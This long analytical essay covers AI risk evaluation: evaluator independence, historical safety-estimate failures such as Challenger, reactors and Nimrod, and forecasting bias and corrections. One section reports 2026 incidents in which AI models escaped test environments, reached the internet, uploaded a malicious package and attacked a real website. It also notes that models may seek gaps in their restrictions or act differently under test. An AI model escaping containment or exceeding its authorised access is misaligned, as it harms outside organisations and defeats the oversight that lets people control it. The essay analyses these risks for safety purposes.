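Several companies now use METR's findings in their safety decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Having one experienced evaluator makes the companies easier to compare, but METR's agreement with all four would not amount to four independent checks, because its methods could miss the same danger at every company.

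Evaluators also need to be free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February risk report, though it requested no redactions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can no longer veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, still needs approval to publish.

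Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, which could introduce bias even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three equally good evaluators estimate a risk, and their errors are independent, average zero and are typically 10 percentage points in size. The lowest of the three estimates will on average be about 8.5 points too low. A company that always hired the evaluator it expected to be least worried could therefore get reassuring results without influencing anyone's work.

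Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These rules reduce the motive to please the company, but evaluators who work beside its staff can still pick up the staff's assumptions. METR researchers outside the embedded team cannot see its work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects confidential information but leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a mistake.

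Close access can still be worthwhile if it makes the evaluators much better informed. Suppose the staff's estimate of a risk is typically off by 10 points, and an outsider with little access is typically off by 20, with independent errors. The best weighted average of the two is typically off by 8.9 points. If full access cuts the outsider's error to 10 points, the average is typically off by less than 8.9 points only if the correlation between the two errors is below 0.6. Evaluators could help keep the correlation low by studying the evidence and recording their own estimates before they hear what the staff think.

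## How earlier safety estimates compare with what happened

Engineers have estimated the chance of disasters in spaceflight and nuclear power since the 1960s, long enough to compare some estimates with outcomes. The best-documented estimates were mostly too low, often by a factor of about 3 to 10, and by much more when managers set failure data aside. A few were too high. No one seems to have counted how often accepted safety cases turn out to be wrong, so these examples do not give a general failure rate.

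### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, collected estimates of how likely a flight was to end in the loss of vehicle and crew. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. As Feynman noted in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

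NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about 1 loss in 68 flights. The engineers' estimate implied an expected 1.35 losses over that many flights, while the managers' estimate implied about a one-in-a-million chance of two or more.

Feynman found a similar spread in estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

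| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

No main-engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle. But if the risk of such a loss had been 1 in 100 per flight, there would still have been a 26 per cent chance of none in 135 flights, so the record does not show which group was right.

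NASA had failure data for solid-fuel boosters, one of which destroyed Challenger. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and each shuttle had two boosters. NASA officials replied that the data came from uncrewed rockets and that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that in an earlier study of the risk of launching plutonium, NASA replaced a historical booster failure rate of about 1 in 40 with an assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

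Officials also treated earlier safe flights as evidence of safety. On several of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep as the worst erosion, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that no one understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

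The engineers' estimates had little influence on the official one. Feynman suspected that managers either exaggerated to protect their funding or sincerely believed their figure, in which case they hardly communicated with their engineers. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, notes that the commission criticised some managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of telling their superiors. Feynman had only praise for how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group, acting like a customer looking for faults, tested each new version and treated any error as serious.

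The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used knowledge from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at each stage. The recalculated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight, hardly changed over the first 25 flights, and then fell by almost a factor of ten by the end of the programme, mostly after the two accidents. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time.

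If the risk was 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights before the accident was only about one in eight. NASA may have been lucky, or the recalculated figure may be too high because the analysts knew which parts had failed. The shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, said in an interview copied on collectSPACE that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. He may be right about the foam that led to the loss of Columbia, but the booster data already pointed to a risk of a few per cent.

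### Nuclear reactors

The standard measure of reactor safety is the expected frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough that a leak could endanger the public. Engineers calculate it by listing the sequences of failures that could cause such damage and combining the failure rates of the parts involved. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives an early example from 1966, when General Electric put the annual chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million. The company reasoned that three subsystems would all have to fail and that each failed only once in 100 years.

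Multiplying the three chances is correct only if the subsystems fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. If failures were independent and each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing that year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would have been about 1 in 85 billion.

Raju compared accident records with the makers' estimates for three newer reactor designs, which ranged from one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years to one in 10 million. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The actual rate up to 2012 was about one in 1,900 reactor-years, and Raju concluded that the estimates were almost certainly wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because the accidents all happened at older reactors. Raju allowed for steady improvements in safety, but a new design might improve safety by more than a steady trend would predict.

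A fairer test is the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years for American plants. The comparison depends on which accidents count:

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant fuel meltdowns at commercial reactors (Raju) | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
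| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (Benjamin and colleagues) | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Three Mile Island only, among American reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

The study's estimate was a quarter of the worldwide rate, counting three accidents. If it had been right for all reactors, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been only about 4 per cent. But the study did not cover Soviet designs such as Chernobyl's. If its estimate was right for the United States alone, the chance of at least one accident there was about 17 per cent, so the American record is not very surprising.

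The NRC, which regulates American reactors, objects to worldwide averages because they ignore differences between plants and decades of improvements. American plants' own recent estimates of their accident risk range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, with a median of 1 in 20,000. The NRC's estimate from the single American accident is about 3 in 10,000, but its uncertainty range, 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, includes the plants' median. The accident record is therefore too short to show that a typical American estimate is wrong.

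Outside criticism affected these estimates more than it did the shuttle's. After a review committee criticised the 1975 study, the NRC announced in 1978 that it did not consider the overall risk figures reliable. The study still helped identify neglected dangers, such as small pipe breaks, which it found could be a greater risk than the large breaks designers had concentrated on.

### The Nimrod safety case

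In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft 18 months before the fire, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

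*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry's main explanation, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The independent adviser offered no protection against this assumption because all three organisations shared it.

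The inquiry also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). This was easier to conclude in hindsight, because the inquiry knew which pipe to look at. But the failure shows that multiplying confidence in each step of a safety case does not protect against a danger that none of the steps covers.

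### Seven analyses of one chemical plant

Disagreement between safety estimates can show that they are unreliable even when there has been no accident. In a European project called ASSURANCE, seven teams independently analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002). The teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude. If two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

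These teams did not see one another's work, so conformity could not have reduced their disagreement. A company that commissions a single analysis does not see this variation and may think the estimate is precise. Combining the seven estimates would reduce the noise, but the exercise cannot show whether the teams also shared a bias, because no one knows the plant's true accident rate.

### Estimates that held up or were too high

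NASA has also greatly overestimated risk. During the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5 per cent. Astronauts then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and no one died in space, although three astronauts had died in a fire on the launch pad. Jones (2018) writes in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* that NASA's administrator feared such numbers would do irreparable harm and stopped the analyses. Jones calls this decision the ultimate cause of the shuttle accidents, because engineers then designed the shuttle without a risk analysis.

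The Apollo estimate may have seemed less accurate than it was because people acted on it. Jones credits the programme's success partly to its engineers' alarm about the danger, which led to cautious designs and careful operations. A warning that prompts people to reduce a risk will later seem exaggerated, so we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the estimate was bad or useful.

Nuclear regulators also overestimated the risk that a reactor's steel vessel, made brittle by radiation, would crack. Later analyses found that the risk was much lower, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then offered plants a less strict way to meet its requirements.

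Famous disasters are a poor guide to how often safety cases are flawed, because inquiries examine the cases that preceded accidents. Suppose companies accept 1,000 safety cases, 100 of them seriously flawed. If a system has a 2 per cent chance of an accident when its safety case is flawed and a 0.1 per cent chance otherwise, we would expect about three accidents, two of them in systems with flawed cases. Someone who read only the accident inquiries would think that two-thirds of safety cases were flawed, when the true figure is a tenth. Counting only accidents would also miss the 98 flawed cases that didn't lead to one.

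Benjamin and colleagues come closest to a systematic review. They compared the known risks of spacecraft, reactors and other equipment with the total risks, which include dangers that engineers had missed or underrated. Total risk was about ten times the known risk in the early years of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times the known risk for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for the Delta rocket, because its designers started from the older Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

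They recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. For a familiar design built without much time pressure, the margin is about equal to the calculated risk. It rises to four times that risk under conditions like the shuttle's, and up to nine times under extreme time pressure with very new technology. These figures are rough. Most of the data came from space programmes, and for the rockets they inferred the known risk from later failure rates, not from predictions made before the first launch.

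### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion has really estimated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(failure) = P(failure given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(failure given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

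Suppose a safety case claims a one in a million chance of failure. Reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of failure if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw, so halving the claimed risk would barely change the total. Other values give these totals, in chances per million:

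| Chance of a flaw | 0.1% failure if flawed | 1% failure if flawed | 10% failure if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 10 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |

Ord and colleagues use research on retracted biomedical papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. If every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would probably be retracted. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws should be higher. But many of these flaws would not affect a paper's main conclusion, and biomedical papers may be a poor guide to engineering.

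Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws in an estimate into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the explosion was about two to four times as powerful as predicted. The calculation may also contain a mistake, such as the mixing of imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999.

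The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of failure if the argument is flawed. One approach is to use the record of similar systems to ask what people would have estimated without the argument. Feynman's figure for mature rockets implies a failure risk of about 1 in 25 for the shuttle's two boosters. Even someone who was 90 per cent sure that NASA's managers were right to put the risk at 1 in 100,000, and otherwise relied on the rocket record, should have estimated it at 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 1 in 250, which is about 400 times the managers' figure.

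Some risks have no such record. Before physicists started a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. A safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion a year, but its argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

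The analysis was flawed because it relied partly on the survival of planets and stars that cosmic rays had struck for billions of years, and no one could be alive to observe the destruction of their own planet. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion a year. The episode supports the claim that expert arguments contain unnoticed flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

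Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though no one can prove them safe. They see no more reason to expect disaster from dropping the pencil than from not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel. In their main example, even someone who thinks their argument for the formula is 90 per cent likely to be wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

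The formula matters most when the claimed risk is tiny, as when a developer claims that a particular system is almost certainly safe. It makes little difference to an estimate of 10 per cent, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that many published estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### What the 2026 AI incidents tested

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

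Neither company appears to have published a formal safety case claiming that these environments were secure, so the incidents are not examples of failed safety cases. The closest document is a pilot report by Anthropic (2025) on a different danger, the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the report as "not currently load-bearing", meaning that the company's safety policy did not yet depend on it. The incidents are still relevant to assumptions that many AI safety cases would need.

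Models at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments that were assumed to contain them. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a configuration error had connected Anthropic's models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. One of these models uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

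The review of 481 million transcripts found four models that had reached the internet. Most of the transcripts presumably came from tests in which the model had no connection or no reason to attack anything, so the rate could still be high among models that had both a connection and a reason. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may count as one containment failure or several, just as Fukushima can count as one accident or three.

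Anthropic also checked recent tests that ran in its own isolated environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach outside systems. Models took advantage of several configuration errors but did not compromise any outside system. Automated monitors did the checking, so any breach they missed would not appear in this result.

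Detection was slow enough to cast doubt on the second assumption. In the hypothetical cyber case that Barrett and colleagues analysed, monitoring had to detect a new type of attack within a day. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old transcripts, and its monitoring had not prevented the attack on the website from recurring. It has since added a system meant to recognise an escape attempt as it happens, block the action, end the task and alert a person. Trial attacks could show how many attempts this system misses.

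The incidents are weak evidence about whether a company would halt a dangerous system. A company loses little by ending a test, but it would lose revenue and customers by withdrawing a product. NASA's managers faced similar pressure from the shuttle's launch schedule, and Feynman found that they had gradually relaxed their safety criteria to keep flights on time.

### Why older industries may mislead

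AI safety estimates could easily be worse than those for rockets and reactors. Engineers can use physics to calculate much of what a rocket or reactor will do, but they have no comparable theory for predicting how a language model will behave in a new situation. Even with that physics, the shuttle's engineers were wrong about how its parts would interact.

Older industries have also had time to learn from failures. For the rockets that Benjamin and colleagues studied, total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed the cause of each failure. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may have abilities that make the old one's safety record irrelevant. If the new model differs little from its predecessor, more of that record should carry over, as it did from the Thor rocket to the Delta.

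Unlike a rocket or a reactor, an AI system may adapt to the measures meant to keep it safe. It may search for a gap in its restrictions while trying to complete a task, and human attackers certainly will. It may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Several barriers that would rarely fail together by chance could therefore all fail against the same model.

Low testing costs give AI developers a large advantage over NASA in measuring risk. NASA could not afford to fly enough complete shuttles to measure a small risk, but a developer can run a model through the same dangerous situation thousands of times before releasing it. This helps only if the tests resemble real use, because an unrealistic test introduces the same error into every run.

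NASA had records of nearly 2,900 rocket flights and chose not to use them, while AI developers have no comparable record of systems like their own. *Big Bang, Low Bar* understates this difference. It argues that AI differs from the shuttle only in degree, since Challenger's engineers had no large statistical trials either and decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement.

Applying the guidelines of Benjamin and colleagues to a new AI system developed under heavy time pressure would mean adding a margin of four to nine times the calculated risk, so a risk of 1 per cent would become 5 to 10 per cent. No AI accident record yet supports those multipliers, so they are more useful as a reason to distrust a low estimate than as a way to correct it.

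## Whether a known group bias can be corrected

Adding members does not reduce a group's bias, but anyone who knows the size of the bias can correct for it. If a panel always forecasts benchmark scores 8 points too low, readers can add 8 points. But past errors in AI forecasts vary so much in size that a correction based on them can easily add more error than it removes.

### The case for moving AI forecasts

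The argument for a correction has four premises:

1. Groups have mostly forecast too little AI progress.
2. Whatever caused those errors is still at work.
3. The errors are similar enough in size to predict the next one.
4. Forecasters have not already allowed for them.

If all four conditions hold, readers should correct the next forecast by the group's usual error, either raising it or moving its date earlier. The benchmark record gives some support to the claim that groups err in one direction, but it may contain only about three independent bursts of progress.

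The claim about size does worse. The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed had four benchmarks scored in per cent. Suppose someone had corrected each median forecast by the average miss on the other three:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Correction | Corrected forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88 | +11.1 | 99.1 | 80.9 |
| Cybench | 62 | +2.1 | 64.1 | 82 |
| OSWorld | 60 | +4.5 | 64.5 | 72.6 |
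| FrontierMath | 40 | +8.5 | 48.5 | 40.7 |

Two forecasts improve and two get worse. The typical (root-mean-square) error rises from 12.3 to 14.0 points, even though the forecasts were too low on average.

Suppose a group's forecasts have a true bias b, and its n past misses scatter independently around b with standard deviation s. Leaving the next forecast alone adds b² to its expected squared error. Correcting it by the average past miss removes the bias but adds s²/n, because that average is uncertain. A full correction therefore helps only if b is larger than s/√n. With a bias of 8 points, a scatter of 20 and three past misses, a full correction adds 133 and no correction adds 64. The best correction is a fraction b²/(b² + s²/n) of the average miss. In this example the fraction is about a third and adds only 43, but calculating it requires knowing b.

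Even the size of a past error can be unclear. The expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was 19 points below the score the Forecasting Research Institute reported soon afterwards, but 39 points below the 53 per cent that Todd gives for the end of 2025. If both scores refer to the same 15 problems, they differ by only three problems.

It is also hard to tell whether the cause of a bias persists. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, the project's forecasters moved their forecasts to 2027. Lifland and colleagues investigated why events had differed from their model's predictions but reached no strong conclusions.

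Some forecasters have already adjusted. Todd reports wrongly doubting the faster trend and misreading low benchmark scores, then correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. Todd now suspects the opposite error, because a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

The evidence from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is mixed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-point scale of technologies' importance, experts raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.20 points and superforecasters by 0.39. But before the survey closed, AI had nearly reached the panel's end-of-year forecast for the length of software tasks it could complete, so these forecasters may not have adjusted enough.

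Correcting a forecast that someone has already corrected counts the same evidence twice. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. Moving it three years earlier again would give 2024, which has already passed. In *AI #194*, thezvi thought that people had changed their timelines too much after the report, and that only part of the change was catching up on earlier evidence.

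### Whether benchmark errors carry over

A correction learned from benchmarks may not apply to AGI dates. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks measure little of what such machines would need.

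Suppose a panel expects AGI in 2050, 24 years from now, but AI is improving twice as fast as the panel assumed. If the panel was right about how much improvement AGI requires, the date becomes 2038. If AGI requires one and a half times as much improvement as the panel thought, the date is 2044, and if it requires twice as much, the date is still 2050. The panel's errors in forecasting benchmarks provide evidence about how fast AI is improving, but hardly any about how much improvement AGI requires.

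Forecasts of different social effects need different corrections. Doubling the 2025 survey's forecasts would have nearly corrected the one for revenue, but it would have worsened the one for public concern, which was already too high.

The survey's forecasts on risk do not suggest a simple correction either. Respondents gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and a 65 per cent chance that it would do the same for the models' ability to act autonomously. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and many doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help. All three changes happened. Three outcomes are too few to show a bias, and how companies rate their own models depends on more than what AI can do.

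### An experiment in which correction worked

In *Crowd control*, the clearest success, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) corrected people's tendency to underestimate large quantities. They put 216 students in 18 groups of 12 and asked them 36 questions about general knowledge and numbers of objects. Each student gave a private estimate, saw between 1 and 11 estimates from the rest of the group, and answered again.

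In data from an earlier study with 98 questions, the researchers had found a regular pattern:

log(median estimate) ≈ 0.9 × log(true value)

If the true value is 1 million, its base-10 logarithm is 6. The median estimate is then about 250,000, which has a logarithm of about 5.4. Dividing 5.4 by 0.9 gives 6, so the researchers could estimate how far to correct an answer without knowing the true value.

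Students saw some of their group's estimates but were not told the corrected figure. In one condition, they saw the estimates closest to that figure, which were usually somewhat above the group's median. In the other two, they saw the estimates closest to the median or estimates chosen at random. The group's accuracy improved much more in the first condition than in the other two, where it improved slightly. Individual accuracy improved in all three.

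The method worked because students moved their estimates partway towards the ones they saw. They also gave more weight to estimates above their own than to those below, which reduced the bias even when the estimates they saw were random.

Simply dividing the logarithm of every estimate by 0.9 improved the group's accuracy by about as much, but it made individuals less accurate because it also raises estimates that are already too high. For example, if the truth is 1 million, it would turn a guess of 2 million into about 10 million.

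AI forecasting lacks several of the conditions that made this possible. Jayles and colleagues could measure the bias on many questions with known answers, and it hardly changed on new ones. The slope was 0.91 in the earlier study, 0.88 on reused questions and 0.91 on new ones. People who forecast AI have far fewer independent results to learn from, and they can read about their past errors and change how they forecast.

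The students also did not know how the researchers had chosen the estimates. If the organisers of an AI panel showed members only the more aggressive forecasts without telling them, they would be steering the panel based on their own view of its bias. Members would probably move towards those forecasts even if that view was wrong. Telling them about the selection would be more honest, but they might then discount the forecasts.

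The 0.9 rule doesn't work for dates either, because its result depends on the unit of time. It would turn a wait of 24 years into 34 years if the forecaster had counted in years, or 45 years if the forecaster had counted in months. Both changes also make the forecast later, which is the wrong direction if the panel is understating progress.

### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large something will become if it keeps growing by the same percentage. People tend to project growth that is closer to a straight line. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition, and often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

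Such a bias could explain why AI forecasts are often too low, but no one seems to have directly demonstrated it in expert AI forecasters. In the 2025 survey, many of the respondents who explained their revenue forecasts multiplied the starting figure by two or three. They understood that revenue was multiplying but chose too low a rate. Todd's misreading of benchmark scores is a closer example of the bias, but it is one person's account.

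The expert panel's forecasts of task length look more suspicious. The median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace, the record would reach eight hours in autumn 2027 if it kept doubling about every seven months, or in the second half of 2028 if it rose by the same number of hours each year. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, later than even linear growth implies. The superforecasters' median was 2028, close to linear growth.

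Panel members may have expected progress to slow, so this pattern does not prove that they misunderstood compounding. The calculation also combines medians from two separate questions. Forecasters who all assume exponential growth can still disagree about its pace. In the same month, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland thought task length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which implies a record of about 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

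Researchers could test for the bias by telling forecasters to assume a fixed doubling time and asking them what value it would produce after three years. If their answers were too low, a calculator would help. If their answers were correct, the forecasters would need better evidence about the pace of progress.

### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a group's average probability further from 50 per cent. The calculation usually uses log-odds, which for a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and equal zero at 50 per cent. The forecaster averages the members' log-odds, multiplies the result by a number greater than 1, and converts it back to a probability.

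Suppose three people each start at 50 per cent, see some evidence, and move to 70 per cent, which is odds of 7 to 3. The natural logarithm of those odds is 0.85. If their evidence was independent, someone who knew all of it should add the three log-odds to get 2.54, a probability of 93 per cent. No member is that confident because no member has seen all the evidence. Multiplying the average log-odds by 3 gives the same answer.

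If all three saw the same evidence, the right answer is still 70 per cent, and multiplying by 3 makes the forecast overconfident. The expected Brier scores show how much this matters:

| Evidence | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Shared | 0.21 | 0.26 |

When members share evidence, the extremised forecast scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent. Real groups are between these two cases, so the right multiplier is usually between 1 and the number of members.

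The base rate also matters. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10 per cent and three people with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 20 per cent. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, and together the evidence gives a probability of 56 per cent. Multiplying the average log-odds by 3 would instead give 1.5 per cent, because it moves the estimate further from 50 per cent rather than further from the base rate.

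Extremising would have made the 2022 tournament's errors on AI worse. Superforecasters gave a 9.3 per cent chance to the MATH score that AI reached. Extremising that forecast by multiplying its log-odds by 2 would have reduced it to about 1 per cent.

Li and colleagues combined their language models' forecasts using a related method, a weighted average that gives more weight to copies whose probabilities are far from 50 per cent. Unlike extremising, it cannot give a result outside the range of the copies' forecasts. Using equal weights instead worsened the Brier score from 0.178 to 0.196.

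The weighting had a plausible basis there, because the most extreme quarter of predictions were right 95 per cent of the time and the least extreme quarter only 63 per cent. Copies that read partly different documents were no more confident than copies that read the same ones, but their forecasts varied 1.7 times as much, so their confidence reflected more varied evidence. AI forecasters who rely on the same METR report are more like the copies that read the same documents.

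### Separating shared from private information

In 2019 Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a way to correct for shared information. Each member gives an estimate and predicts the average of the others' estimates. If members have private evidence that points to a higher value than the shared evidence does, their estimates will tend to be higher than their predictions of the average, because each assumes that the others rely partly on the shared evidence.

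Suppose the public evidence suggests a benchmark score of 40, the true score will be 60, and members' private evidence averages 60. If everyone gives half their weight to each kind, the average estimate is 50. On average, members predict that others will say 45, halfway between the public 40 and the 50 they themselves expect. If w is the weight on private evidence, the correction is

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)/w

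which gives 50 + 5/0.5 = 60. Organisers rarely know w. A cautious version sets it to 1, which gives 55 and removes half of the error.

The method cannot remove a bias in the private evidence. If that evidence averages 50 instead of 60, the full correction gives 50. The method also assumes that people predict their colleagues' answers sensibly, which they may not. In Caviola and Saad's survey on digital minds, AI research and policy experts gave a median estimate of 50 per cent, but their average guess of their group's answer was 32. The cautious correction would raise their figure to 68. The seven professional forecasters gave a median estimate of 15, and their average guess of their group's answer was 30.4, so the same correction would give them a probability slightly below zero.

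The expert panel has collected only part of what Palley and Soll's method requires. Its scenario question, quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025), concerned only how colleagues would vote in 2030. The method would also need each person's own forecast and a prediction of what colleagues think now.

### Comparing ways to run a panel

Organisers can also try to prevent errors instead of correcting the final number. Five practical designs target different problems:

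| Design | What it can reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimates before discussion | Herding within the panel | It cannot undo earlier influence |
| Separate reporting of own and deferring views | Double counting of one source | People struggle to keep the two apart |
| Anonymous numbers | The influence of reputation and talkativeness | Members cannot pass on evidence |
| Mixed membership | Biases that differ between groups | Recruitment and members' time |
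| Published scoring | Repeated errors on similar questions | Slow feedback on distant events |

Collecting private estimates requires only one more question and lets organisers measure how far discussion moved the group. There is little direct evidence that these estimates make the final forecast more accurate, because the main experiments collected them in every condition.

The case for reporting two views rests on arithmetic, such as the earlier example of 20 newcomers, which assumed independent errors. No experiment has tested the practice on AGI dates. The AI Futures Project does something similar by publishing its models' results separately from its forecasters' overall judgements. In November its models' dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, so readers can see how much the date depends on the choice of model.

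In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) had groups of 12 answer 42 questions and showed them either a list of other people's anonymous estimates or only the average. Accuracy improved by a similar amount either way, but people moved further towards others' estimates when they saw only the average. A panel that wants to preserve disagreement should therefore show the list. Sharing only numbers may also waste what members know, as Li and colleagues' test of discussion without reasons suggests.

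Including both experts and superforecasters in a panel protects against choosing the less accurate group, since experts were closer on the 2022 tournament's benchmarks and superforecasters were closer on the trial of laboratory novices. But both groups erred in the same direction each time, so mixing them would have given an error between the two. A mixed panel also takes a lot of work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, over the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total.

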